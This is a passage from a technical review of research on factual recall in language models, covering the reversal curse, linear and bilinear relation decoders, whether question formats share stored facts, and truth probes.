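The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data, so the fact was not even weakly available. The same pattern appeared with a Llama model, smaller versions of GPT-3 and a larger training set. Models can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so they fail here because they can't retrieve the fact when they start from the description.

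In the explanation Berglund and colleagues sketch, training on "A is B" adjusts the model to predict B after A. This may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but this training doesn't reward adding information about A to its representation of B.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of each parent, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. They call their conclusions tentative because they did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on. The pairs also came only from questions that GPT-4 answered correctly in one direction, so its score in the other direction would probably have been lower even if the direction of the question had no effect.

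### How far the problem extends

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the curse as a model handling "a R b" but having difficulty with "b R⁻¹ a", where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R. The inverse of "mother", for example, is "child". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names without inverting the relation may not give a valid question, and that a test built this way may reward a model for reversing too readily. A sparrow is a bird, but a bird need not be a sparrow. Berglund's data avoid this problem because each description fits only one invented person, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out.

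Training on more text does not remove the problem by itself. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that it still appears after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few words to be very common and most to be rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order even in a huge collection of text. Training on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact, greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

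The gap is much smaller in recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. For stored facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones without reasoning first. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. These figures are not directly comparable with the near-zero scores of 2023, because Berglund and colleagues controlled the order of every training sentence, whereas facts from Wikipedia may also appear elsewhere in the opposite order. GPT-5 may therefore have learned many of the facts separately in each direction.

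In multiple-choice tests, nine models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that *Delving into the Reversal Curse* had already found that models can recognise an answer they fail to produce. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models link the two entities in both directions but have trouble recalling the link.

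However, a link in one direction would be enough to pass the multiple-choice test. For example, one fact is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the question asks which band first played there and the options are Oasis and Blur, a model can recall where each band started and choose the one that matches, without having to recall the band from the club. The same strategy might explain why reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2, since the model can think of candidates and check each one. Calderon and colleagues argue instead that reasoning helps the model find a stored fact. They found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that such models had failed to recall directly, but far fewer facts that did not appear to be stored. That pattern fits both explanations, because checking a candidate also requires the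 stored fact.

### Name order and the meaning of relations

A reversed question can fail because the model has not learned that "son" is the inverse of "father", or because the question gives the second name in the training sentence and asks for the first. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these causes by training small models from scratch on text about invented people. After training on "A is the father of B", a model can be asked "Who is the son of A?", which uses the inverse relation but still goes from A to B, or "Who is the father of B?", which keeps the same relation but goes from B to A.

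With suitable training data, the models answered over 95% of questions of the first type correctly, even though the text never stated those facts. They did far worse when they had to start from B. The difference almost disappeared when the text gave people's jobs in both orders. It was also nearly absent in a diffusion model, which need not produce words from left to right, although Zhu and colleagues call their training of that model immature. The order of the names was therefore the main obstacle in these small models. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether this also holds for models pretrained on ordinary text.

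Other training methods can help models answer reversed questions without storing both directions as one record. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied methods that hide parts of a sentence and train the model to restore them, so it sometimes must predict A from B. On Berglund's celebrities, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 86.4% in BERT and 45.0% in Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3. When training never hid A, accuracy fell to 0%.

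Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the internal states from which the models produce their answers. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They also trained a linear probe to recognise the difference between these two states. For the method that still writes from left to right, the probe could not distinguish this difference from the difference between the states for a fact and an unrelated fact. They infer that the models store the two directions as separate entries, though they cannot rule out a nonlinear link. If they are right, a model can answer both questions consistently just because it has memorised two statements that happen to agree.

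### Affine maps, translations and bilinear scores

Each layer of a language model represents an entity as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers have proposed three simple formulas for how a relation r connects its subject's vector s to its object's vector o.

| Structure | Formula | Reversed relation | Relation 1 followed by relation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map | o = W_r s + b_r | W_r⁻¹(o − b_r), if W_r has an inverse | W₂(W₁s + b₁) + b₂ |
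| Translation | s + v_r = o | Subtract v_r | Add v₁ + v₂ |
| Bilinear score | sᵀ M_r o, which is high for true facts | M_rᵀ | M₁M₂ |

Hernandez and colleagues introduced the affine version for language models in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). A model passes the subject's vector s through many layers before it predicts the object, but for any one relation, a single matrix W_r and vector b_r may approximate the full calculation. To estimate W_r, the researchers calculate how much each number in the output changes when each number in s changes slightly. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian, which they average over a few examples of the relation. The vector b_r is the average of what remains after subtracting the Jacobian times s from the output. They test the approximation by passing W_r s + b_r to the model's output step and checking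 which word the model predicts.

Affine maps are hard to reverse when many subjects share an object. Paris and Lyon are both in France, so no formula can recover one particular city from "France". Chanin and colleagues partly got around this in 2024 with a pseudoinverse, an approximate inverse that exists for every matrix. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* explains that applying the pseudoinverse of "city is in country" to "France" gives a vector that helps to pick out French cities. Affine maps are also awkward to chain in practice, because Hernandez's maps take a vector from an earlier layer and produce one for the last layer, which another map cannot simply take as its input.

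A translation represents a relation as one fixed vector that, when added to any subject's vector, gives the vector of its object. Merullo and colleagues found structures of this kind in language models in 2024. A translation can only approximate a relation in which several subjects share an object. For example, if adding the "mother" vector to two brothers' vectors gave exactly the same result, the brothers' vectors would have to be identical.

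The bilinear score is the RESCAL formula, with a model's internal vectors in place of fitted descriptions of entities. It rates a pair of entities instead of producing an object, so answering a question means comparing the scores of several candidates. Reversal is simple because the score is a single number, and transposing a number does not change it:

sᵀ M_r o = (sᵀ M_r o)ᵀ = oᵀ M_rᵀ s

The right-hand side is a bilinear score with o as the subject and s as the object. If M_r scores "the husband of s is o", then M_rᵀ scores "the wife of o is s". This works even when many subjects share an object, because the transposed matrix gives all those subjects high scores.

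A family of three shows why multiplying matrices composes relations. Let Ann be (1, 0, 0), Bob (0, 1, 0) and Cal (0, 0, 1). Ann is Cal's mother, so M_mother has a 1 in row 3, column 1, and zeros elsewhere. Bob is Ann's husband, so M_husband has a 1 in row 1, column 2, and zeros elsewhere. The product M_mother M_husband has a single 1, in row 3, column 2, so Cal's father is Bob. The order matters. M_husband M_mother contains only zeros because Bob's mother is not in the data. In a real model the vectors for different people overlap, so the product also includes some false pairs, and the rule is approximate.

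### Decoders that extract shared properties

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* examines, as a group, the affine decoders for all 47 relations in Hernandez's data, such as a country's capital, a person's occupation and the opposite of an adjective. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, each entity vector has 4,096 numbers, so each decoder's matrix has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, entries. The 47 matrices have about 788 million entries in total.

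The researchers replaced all of these with one small tensor network, a group of tensors multiplied together to produce the matrix for any relation. The simpler of their two designs is a Tucker model, whose core combines shortened vectors for subject, relation and object. If the shortened vectors have 100, 8 and 100 numbers, the network has 4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) + 100 × 8 × 100 = 931,968 numbers. Networks with fewer than a million numbers predicted the right object more often than the full set of decoders estimated by the Jacobian method, whose average accuracy was 41%.

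This comparison favours the networks, because the researchers trained them on the correct objects but estimated each Jacobian decoder from only eight examples. A network with a million parameters could also memorise many of the data's 11,000 or so subject-object pairs. But two results suggest that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. Separate compressed matrices for each relation did worse than a shared network, and small networks failed to learn even their training pairs when the researchers replaced the entity vectors with random ones.

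Pairs left out of training are a better test, and they show that the decoders carry over to new subjects, but only modestly. On an extended set of 79 relations, the network predicted 42% of unseen objects, compared with 30% for always naming the relation's most common object. It beat that baseline on 49 relations, tied on 8 and did worse on 22.

To find out why the decoders compress so well, the researchers applied each one to the subjects of every other relation. Several were right more than 70% of the time on relations they had not come from, whereas a decoder specific to one relation should fail on the others. Decoders for the typical gender of an occupation, of a degree subject and of a personality trait were almost interchangeable, and the occupation decoder was more accurate on traits than the trait decoder. Decoders for relations that end in a country also worked on each other's subjects.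 A few overlaps had nothing to do with meaning. For example, the decoder for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because a superlative usually starts like its adjective, as "biggest" does with "big". The same grouping appeared in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. The researchers conclude that the decoders mostly extract general properties, such as the country associated with a subject.

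A model that answered questions this way would make a mistake about Marie Curie, who was born in what is now Poland and worked in France. A decoder that extracts one associated country would give the same answer for her birthplace and her workplace. Each answer would perfectly predict the other, but one would be wrong. The shared shift towards "Oracle Corporation" in Chen and colleagues' software questions is a similar case. But the affine decoders are often wrong and capture only part of what the model computes, so the model may distinguish the two countries through a nonlinear process that the decoders miss.

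The networks could also produce decoders for relations left out of training. For ordinary relations, this worked only when a training relation was so similar in meaning that its decoder would have worked just as well. For additions and subtractions such as "plus 6", accuracy on unseen relations was 96%. Numbers are far more regular than facts about people and places, so the arithmetic result is weak evidence about factual beliefs.

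### A bilinear structure in models trained on invented families

Kim and colleagues looked for all three structures in models they trained from scratch on 1,000 invented families. Each family has ten members, connected by eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For half of the families, the training text includes all 36 facts. For the other half, it omits the father and mother relations but still includes the son and daughter relations. The researchers then test the models on the missing relations. For example, a model trains on "Ebony Scott Wall son Julian Scott Wall" and later has to complete "Julian Scott Wall mother".

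The researchers trained 27 models, with nine settings of weight decay and three random starting points for each. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, which makes it less likely to memorise each fact separately. All 27 models learned their training text perfectly, but those with a weight decay below 1.0 did poorly on the missing parents. At higher settings, some models became almost perfect and others still failed, depending on the starting point.

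This task was easier than Berglund's. Each training document contained all of a family's facts in random order, so a child's name often came before the parent's, whereas each of Berglund's documents was short and contained only one fact. The shared surname also narrowed the answer to ten people. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to reverse relations, but not that stronger weight decay would have the same effect on a model trained on ordinary text.

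Kim and colleagues compared the internal representations of a model that got more than 98% of the missing parents right with those of a model that got fewer than 40%. They used the vectors of 1,250 people to fit a matrix M_r for each relation, so that the bilinear score was close to 1 for true pairs and 0 for false ones. They then tested the matrices on 125 other families. In the successful model, the bilinear probe's accuracy peaked above 95% in the middle layers. A probe that recognised only the surname and the relation would be right a third of the time, because each family has three possible answers for each relation. The affine and translation probes stayed near or below a third, except that the translation probe worked for husbands and wives. In the unsuccessful model, all three probes did badly.

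The bilinear probe had an advantage because it fits 896², or about 803,000, parameters for each relation, while a translation has only 896. Kim and colleagues estimated each affine map from ten examples rather than fitting it, though using up to 500 examples did not help. But the bilinear probe's flexibility alone can't explain the result, because the same probe failed on the unsuccessful model.

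The fitted matrices also passed the algebraic tests. In the successful model, the transposed matrix for "husband" identified wives, and combining the matrices for "mother" and "husband" identified fathers. (Kim and colleagues print the second product in the opposite order to the one their score implies.) But the transposition tests covered only spouses and siblings. The inverse of "mother" is "son or daughter", which is not one of the eight relations, so the researchers had no direct counterpart to test. It is therefore still uncertain whether the successful model found the missing parents by something like transposition.

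Coda-Forno and colleagues found no simple link between a fact and its reverse, which seems to conflict with the findings of Kim and colleagues, but both results could be true of the same model. Kim and colleagues compared the vectors of people, whereas Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the states from which a model answers two questions. A bilinear structure does not require a constant difference between those states.

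### Whether a change spreads to related facts

If a model uses the bilinear structure to answer questions, changing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it. Kim and colleagues tested this by training a single layer until the model learned that a woman had a new husband. They then checked whether the model named her as the new husband's wife, him as her children's father, and the children as his. They made 50 such changes to each model, one at a time, and repeated them for every layer.

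Successful and unsuccessful models both learned who the new husband was almost perfectly. In the successful models, the change usually spread to the related facts and left unrelated facts alone, while in the others it hardly spread. Kim and colleagues note that methods for editing pretrained models also tend to leave the reversed fact unchanged.

Across the models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy correlated strongly with how well changes spread (R² = 0.939, meaning that a straight line based on one measure accounts for about 94% of the variation in the other). This may largely reflect a difference between two groups of models. If one group scored high on both measures and the other scored low on both, R² would be high even if the probe predicted nothing within either group. Successful training could also have caused both the bilinear structure and the spread of changes. To show that the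 spread depends on the structure, researchers would have to disrupt the structure in a successful model and see whether changes stopped spreading. Changes spread best from layers 1 to 4, while the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that a change has to happen while the structure is still forming.

All of these models learned from artificial sentences about families. Kim and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and have not verified that large pretrained models contain the same structure. They doubt that such models represent all knowledge in one way. None of the later studies discussed here fits a bilinear score to a large pretrained model. One practical difficulty is that a single M_r in GPT-J would have about 16.8 million entries to fit, but Hernandez's data contain only 24 country-capital pairs.

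A tester could look for a similar pattern in a model's answers, without examining its internal vectors, by fitting RESCAL to a table of the answers, with one matrix for forward questions and another for reversed ones. If the answers agree across directions, each matrix should be close to the transpose of the other. The same match would appear if the model stored the forward and reversed versions of each fact separately.

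## Whether different questions draw on the same stored fact

A language model may store each fact once, as a database holds one record of France's capital and reads it for every query about the capital. Under this single-store hypothesis, a model that could use a fact to answer an open question could also use it to judge a true-or-false statement, and damaging the stored fact would affect both answers. Alternatively, a model may learn a fact for each question form on its own, much as it may store a fact and its reverse separately.

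In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether different question forms draw on the same stored fact. They tracked when facts appear in each question form during training, and switched off small parts of trained models. They conclude that models store facts in ways specific to the question form. Their results are strong evidence against a single store that serves every form equally well, but weaker evidence for separate stores.

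### When a fact appears in each question form

Elhelo and colleagues used 230 facts, 46 from each of five relations: countries' capitals, countries' official languages, landmarks' countries, companies' headquarters and the instruments people play. They asked about each fact in six forms: sentence completion, fill-in-the-blank, open question, multiple choice, true-or-false, and negative multiple choice ("What is NOT the capital city of France?"). Each form had ten wordings. They tested 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, copies of the model saved at successive points in training.

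A fact appears in a form at the first checkpoint where the model gives the right answer an average probability above 0.6, on a scale adjusted so that guessing scores zero. A form becomes usable at the first checkpoint where the model reliably answers at least 25% of the facts in it. If all forms read the same store, then for fact f and form t:

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other forms), E(t))

Here E(f, t) is the training step at which fact f appears in form t, E(f, other forms) is the earliest step at which f appears in any other form, and E(t) is the step at which form t becomes usable. For example, multiple choice became usable at about step 99,000. If the model could already complete "The capital city of France is" at step 80,000, it should pick Paris from a list by step 99,000. If it learned the capital only at step 120,000, it should pass both tests from then on.

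Elhelo and colleagues excluded pairs of a fact and a form that could not test this rule, such as a fact paired with the form in which it first appeared. Of the remaining 1,031 pairs, 47.9% broke the rule. In the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, 50.3% did. Changing the probability threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 left the smaller model's figure at around 50%, but the larger model's fell to 44.7% at 0.4 and 33.5% at 0.8.

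These failure rates probably overstate the evidence against a single store, because a form counts as usable once the model can answer a quarter of the facts in it. Negative multiple choice, for instance, became usable at step 868,000, long after the model could answer most of the other forms. If exactly a quarter of the facts had passed at that point, nearly all the others could have counted as failures, even if the model was just starting to handle the word "NOT". The actual failure rate for this form was 58%. Sentence completion had the highest rate, at 68%, but a model that knows the capital of France might reasonably continue "The capital city of France is" with "located" or "one".

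After a fact appeared in a form where the model must produce the answer itself, it appeared on time in other forms in 40% to 90% of cases, leaving aside true-or-false statements. After a fact appeared in a form that offers options or a statement to judge, the range was 3% to 42%. A single store can explain this difference if records vary in strength, since a weak record of Australia's capital may be enough for the model to choose Canberra over Hanoi, Sofia and Dublin but not to name it unprompted. A single store less easily explains why the model could already produce some facts in one form but not in another.

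### A fact effect plus a form effect

Elhelo and colleagues also tested the hypothesis with an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a set of measurements into parts with different sources. They took the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, and modelled it as:

y = average + fact effect + form effect + interaction + variation between wordings

Without the interaction, this is the additive model of row and column effects from the completion test, with facts as rows and forms as columns. The interaction is whatever those effects leave unexplained for a particular fact in a particular form. The table shows the percentage of the variance from each source.

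| Stage of training | Form | Fact | Interaction | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (about step 14,000) | 84 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| End of main pretraining | 60 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Final model | 3 | 35 | 23 | 39 |

At every checkpoint, the test rejected the statistical model without an interaction. With 230 facts, five forms and ten wordings, chance variation between wordings would produce only about 3 or 4 of the 23 percentage points of interaction in the final model.

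In the final model, the fact and form effects account for 38% of the variance. Adding the interaction brings this to 61%, which is the most that any method could predict from the fact and the form alone. A tester who knows how well the model does on a fact overall, and how hard each form is, can predict about 62% of the predictable variation (38/61). To predict the rest, the tester needs to find patterns in the interaction. Some probably exist, because the analysis does not separate relations from individual facts. If the multiple-choice questions about companies were unusually clumsily worded, all 46 company facts would share the effect, and a low-rank model could learn it.

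However, rejecting the additive model does not rule out a single stored record for each fact. Suppose that a model stores one fact with strength 1 and another with strength 3, and that multiple choice doubles the effect of a record. The scores are then 1 and 3 for open questions, and 2 and 6 for multiple choice. Changing the form adds 1 to the first fact's score and 3 to the second's, so there is an interaction even though each fact has only one record. A rank-one model, which multiplies one strength per fact by one sensitivity per question form, fits these scores exactly. The analysis would be more informative if it also tested whether such a model could explain the interaction.

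### Switching off the parameters behind one answer

In the second experiment, Elhelo and colleagues searched for the parts of a model that support one fact in one form, such as Paris in an open question. They considered neurons, which are the individual units in a model's layers, and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A mask is a list of the parts to switch off. For each fact and form, the researchers trained a mask to meet three criteria while including as few parts as possible:

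- Necessity: switching off these parts should make the model fail on that fact in that form.
- Sufficiency: the researchers replaced "France" in the question with meaningless letters, then copied in the activity that these parts had shown when the question was intact. The model should answer "Paris" again.
- Specificity: neither change should affect the same fact in other forms, or other facts in the same form.

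The researchers trained masks on five wordings of each form and tested them on two others. They used only facts that the models answered accurately in every form. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off the parts for a country's official language reduced accuracy on the chosen fact and form by 29% to 89%. Accuracy changed by no more than 8% for the same fact in other forms, or for other facts in the same form. Copying in the saved activity recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing. OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results. In Gemma-2-27B, tested on two relations, accuracy on the chosen fact and form fell by 10% to 93%, while accuracy on other answers changed by at most 2%.

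The researchers had required the masks for different forms of a fact not to overlap. Without this requirement, the masks still shared only about 5% of their neurons, compared with 0.4% for random sets of neurons from the same layers. In the larger Gemma model, however, copying in the activity for a fill-in-the-blank question about an official language also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on the open question.

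Elhelo and colleagues considered whether a shared store with a separate readout for each form could explain these results. They argue that switching off the readout for open questions would harm every open question, and switching off the store would harm the fact in every form. Neither happened, and what the mask removed was specific to both the fact and the form. They argue that a readout this specific already encodes the fact, so calling it a readout instead of a store makes no difference.

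This argument has a gap, because the search could not have found a shared store even if the model had one. Switching off a shared store would damage the other forms, and the specificity criterion penalises any mask that does so. The masks show that some parts of the model matter for one fact in one form, but they do not rule out a shared store upstream. The sufficiency test does not rule one out either, because the researchers copied activity from a run in which the model had read "France". Another part of the model may already have looked up Paris, and the masked parts may only have passed it on. The difference between a readout and a store matters in practice, because if there is one record upstream, changing it should change the answer in every form.

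A useful control would be to train separate masks for two groups of wordings of the same open question. If those masks were as separate as the masks for different question forms, the method would be finding differences between prompts in general, and the separation between question forms would be much weaker evidence that they draw on different stored facts.

### What happens when the model reasons first

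Elhelo and colleagues then let the models reason in writing before answering. In Gemma-2-9B, they switched off the parts used to recall a landmark's country when the question takes a given form. Accuracy on that form fell by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. When they instead switched off the parts for whichever other form did the most damage, accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% for answers after reasoning. The researchers infer that written reasoning draws on the stores for several forms, which makes it less dependent than direct answering on any one store but more affected by damage to the others.

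A shared store would also fit the evidence. A model that reasons about the Kharga Oasis before answering will probably write a sentence such as "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt", then copy the answer from its own text. Writing that sentence is more like a completion task than a multiple-choice question, so damage to the multiple-choice route would affect the answer less, and damage to a route used for writing sentences would affect it more.

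### Questions that reach the same internal state

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, looked for similarities between questions rather than differences. Rana used Wikidata facts to build 2,256 questions, each with one of 62 answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. Many had one or two rewordings. For example, "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" also appeared as a casual message asking the same thing. At each layer of four models, Rana recorded the internal state from which the model produces its answer.

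An answer's centroid is the average state of all the questions to which the model gave that answer, whether right or wrong. Rana calculated the centroids from questions about half of the people, places and films, then checked whether the state of each question about the other half was closest to the centroid of the answer the model gave. In the table, the onset layer is the layer at which this success rate jumps, and the last four rows refer to a point 90% of the way through the model.

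| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 28 | 42 | 16 |
| Onset layer | 15 | 20 | 26 | 10 |
| Closest to own answer, layer before onset (%) | 32 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Closest to own answer, onset layer (%) | 71 | 67 | 83 | 74 |
| Closest to own answer, late in the model (%) | 94 | 90 | 92 | 86 |
| Same, with centroids from another relation (%) | 91 | 85 | 90 | 76 |
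| Same, with centroids from another wording (%) | 94 | 90 | 92 | 85 |
| Wrong answers corrected by moving the state (%) | 97 | 94 | 97 | 83 |

With the answers shuffled, the success rate was 6% to 8%. A method that used only the spelling of the question, which can give clues such as a Japanese-looking name, reached 11% to 18%.

The last row is from an experiment in which Rana took cases where the models answered wrongly and shifted the state by the vector from the wrong answer's centroid to the right answer's. In late layers this usually produced the right answer, while a random shift of the same length did so only 2% to 4% of the time. Before the onset layer, shifting towards the right answer almost never worked.

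These results do not contradict those of Elhelo and colleagues, because a centroid corresponds to an answer rather than a fact. Questions about thousands of Argentine people, towns and films would all end up near the centroid of Argentina, although the model must have learned those facts separately. Questions about one person's citizenship would also end up there if the model stored that fact in two separate places. Rana also acknowledges that the tests cannot distinguish a centroid from a plan to say a particular word, even though removing the directions that the model uses to write the answers' names made almost no difference. The convergence shows that rewordings and different relations share the last stages of answering, but it is little evidence of where the fact came from.

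Rana's comparison with multiple choice is more direct evidence about storage. In the three larger models, 52% to 60% of wrong answers to open questions were near misses, meaning that the model picked the right answer when it saw four options. In these cases, the right answer's centroid was typically the closest or second closest to the model's state at the onset layer, compared with fourth to eighth for other wrong answers. The open question had therefore usually retrieved some information that favoured the right answer, but not enough for the model to give it. If multiple choice used a completely separate store, there would be no obvious reason for the right answer's centroid to be closer on open questions when the model got the multiple-choice version right. The link is not conclusive, though, because a popular fact might be stronger in both stores.

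### Short and long answers

Models can also fail to use a fact in a longer answer. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, introduced SLAQ, a benchmark that measures this. It has 600 topics, half from popular Wikipedia pages and half from obscure ones, with five questions about each. The researchers asked 16 models each question alone, then asked for all five facts in one longer request.

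In almost every model, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of the questions. But two wrong answers count as a match even if they differ, and every model got both answers wrong more often than it got both right. Suppose a model gets 40% of short answers and 35% of long answers right. If its errors were independent, the two would still match 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 53% of the time. Corrected for chance, an observed match of 75% then gives a score of (0.75 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.47, and some of that will reflect the difference between popular and obscure topics.

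When the answers did not match, the short one was usually right. Accuracy within the long answers also fell steadily, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. A separate store for long answers would not explain this decline, since all five facts belong to the same long answer. Unless the later questions were harder, the models had more trouble retrieving a fact after dealing with several others. Accuracy rose to 57% after four correct answers in a row, but such runs are more likely on popular topics, where the next answer would be easier anyway.

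Obaid ul Islam and colleagues then identified which attention heads and layers mattered most for each answer in four small Qwen models. For facts that a model got right in both formats, the heads and layers that mattered for the short and long answers overlapped by 0.316 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For facts that it got right in only one format, the overlap was 0.272. A simple classifier using several measures of similarity told the two groups apart with 76% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. This is some evidence that consistent answers share more heads and layers, but the difference in overlap is small. When only one answer is right, the two answers also use different words, which may require different heads and layers regardless of where the fact is stored.

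### Separate routes to one store

A model could store a fact once but retrieve it better for some questions than for others. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed how large an effect retrieval can have in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy's training data gave these facts only as statements, while the other's gave them in five forms, including questions and instructions. Both copies then learned the capitals of 1,000 new countries, written only as statements.

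Each copy could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new countries tested. The researchers then used a list form, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen in training. The copy trained only on statements never gave the right capital, while the other gave it 97.7% of the time. The second copy had learned how to respond to such prompts in a first stage, before it learned the facts. Accuracy on the list form was still 63.9% when that stage used the wrong capital for every country, and 90.0% when it used currencies instead of capitals.

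Jang and colleagues also restored most of the missing answers by adding one fixed vector to the internal state just before the answer, which raised accuracy on the list form from 0% to 92.1%. They had calculated the vector from the difference between prompts such as "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", so it contained no information about any capital. The first copy must therefore have already stored the capitals but could not retrieve them when prompted in the list form.

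Elhelo and colleagues' rule would have excluded a failure this complete, because the list form would never have become usable, but a partial failure could pass their threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the list form worked for 60.3% of the facts without the vector and 99.3% with it, so a general weakness in that form had hidden some facts and not others. Without the vector, a tester would have seen a usable form in which about 40% of known facts were missing, and might have concluded that the model stored those facts separately.

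Similar evidence comes from facts that models learned from ordinary text. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that give an instruction with prompts that give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They looked for attention heads whose output describes the task, such as a head that produces words like "cities" when the model has to name a capital. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. The heads were less active when the model answered wrongly, and strengthening them corrected some of the errors. The researchers strengthened the heads using their average activity over many successful prompts. This average carries the task but not the particular answer, so the model must have had the information for the answers that were corrected.

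The three explanations make different predictions:

| Test | One store, equal access | One store, separate routes | Separate stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns a fact in one form | It can use the fact in every form | It can use the fact wherever a route works | It must learn the fact again for other forms |
| A tester strengthens a weak form without adding facts | Little changes | Missing answers appear | Missing answers stay missing |
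| A tester removes the fact's record | Every form fails | Every form fails | Only one form fails |
| The model has learned a falsehood in one form | Every form gives the same wrong answer | Every working form gives the same wrong answer | Other forms may give a different answer |

The results of Jang and colleagues match the middle column in the first two rows. However, their models learned every new fact as a statement, so they could not form a second store for lists. Popular facts appear on the internet in statements, quizzes and tables, and a model trained on a large part of it could learn the same fact separately from each. The reversed questions that Coda-Forno and colleagues studied may be an example. Both explanations could hold in the same model, which might store a fact several times if it appears in many forms and only once if it is rare.

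Recall failures in the largest models are hard to assign to either explanation. Calderon and colleagues report that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro store 95% to 98% of the facts in their benchmark but cannot directly recall 26% to 34% of them. In Gemini 3 Pro, storage differed little between facts from the least and most popular pages (94.5% and 99.5%), but recall of stored facts differed more (63.3% and 84.6%). Calderon and colleagues describe these failures as problems of access. But their storage test supplies the original Wikipedia passage, so the results could also mean that the model has learned the fact only for that passage, which would fit the view that different questions draw on separate stores.

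*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that training a model on its own rare correct answers makes recall more reliable without adding new facts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of an answer and tests whether the model can produce the rest, using incorrect first tokens as a control. Both methods can show that a model has stored a fact, but not how many copies of it the model has.

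Checking whether a model repeats the same false claim across related questions would help to show whether they draw on the same stored fact. An error in a shared fact should produce the same false claim each time, while separately stored facts could produce different ones. Elhelo and colleagues recorded only the probability of the correct answer, and SLAQ counts any two wrong answers as a match, so neither study can show whether the wrong answers agree.

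## What truth probes show about consistency

A truth probe is a small model that predicts, from a language model's internal activations, whether a statement is true. Suppose a model answers "true" to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". A reliable probe could show whether the model also represents both statements as true, or whether the contradiction arises only when it answers. In some models, probes handle negation and simple inferences well, but irrelevant text changes their predictions. Most experiments have not compared those predictions with the model's answers.

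### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". The language model processes each statement, and the researcher records its activations at or near the last word, where they can reflect the whole statement. The result is a vector h of several thousand numbers from one layer. A linear probe turns it into a probability:

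p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The language model does not change. The vector w is called a truth direction because shifting the activations along it raises the probability of "true". Mass-mean probing is a simpler method that sets w to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

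Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and one near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly backwards. For *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on statements about animals. With Llama-3.1-8B, all four had an AUROC of 1.0 on new statements. When the researchers replaced the language model's parameters with random numbers, the AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were detecting something the language model had learned.

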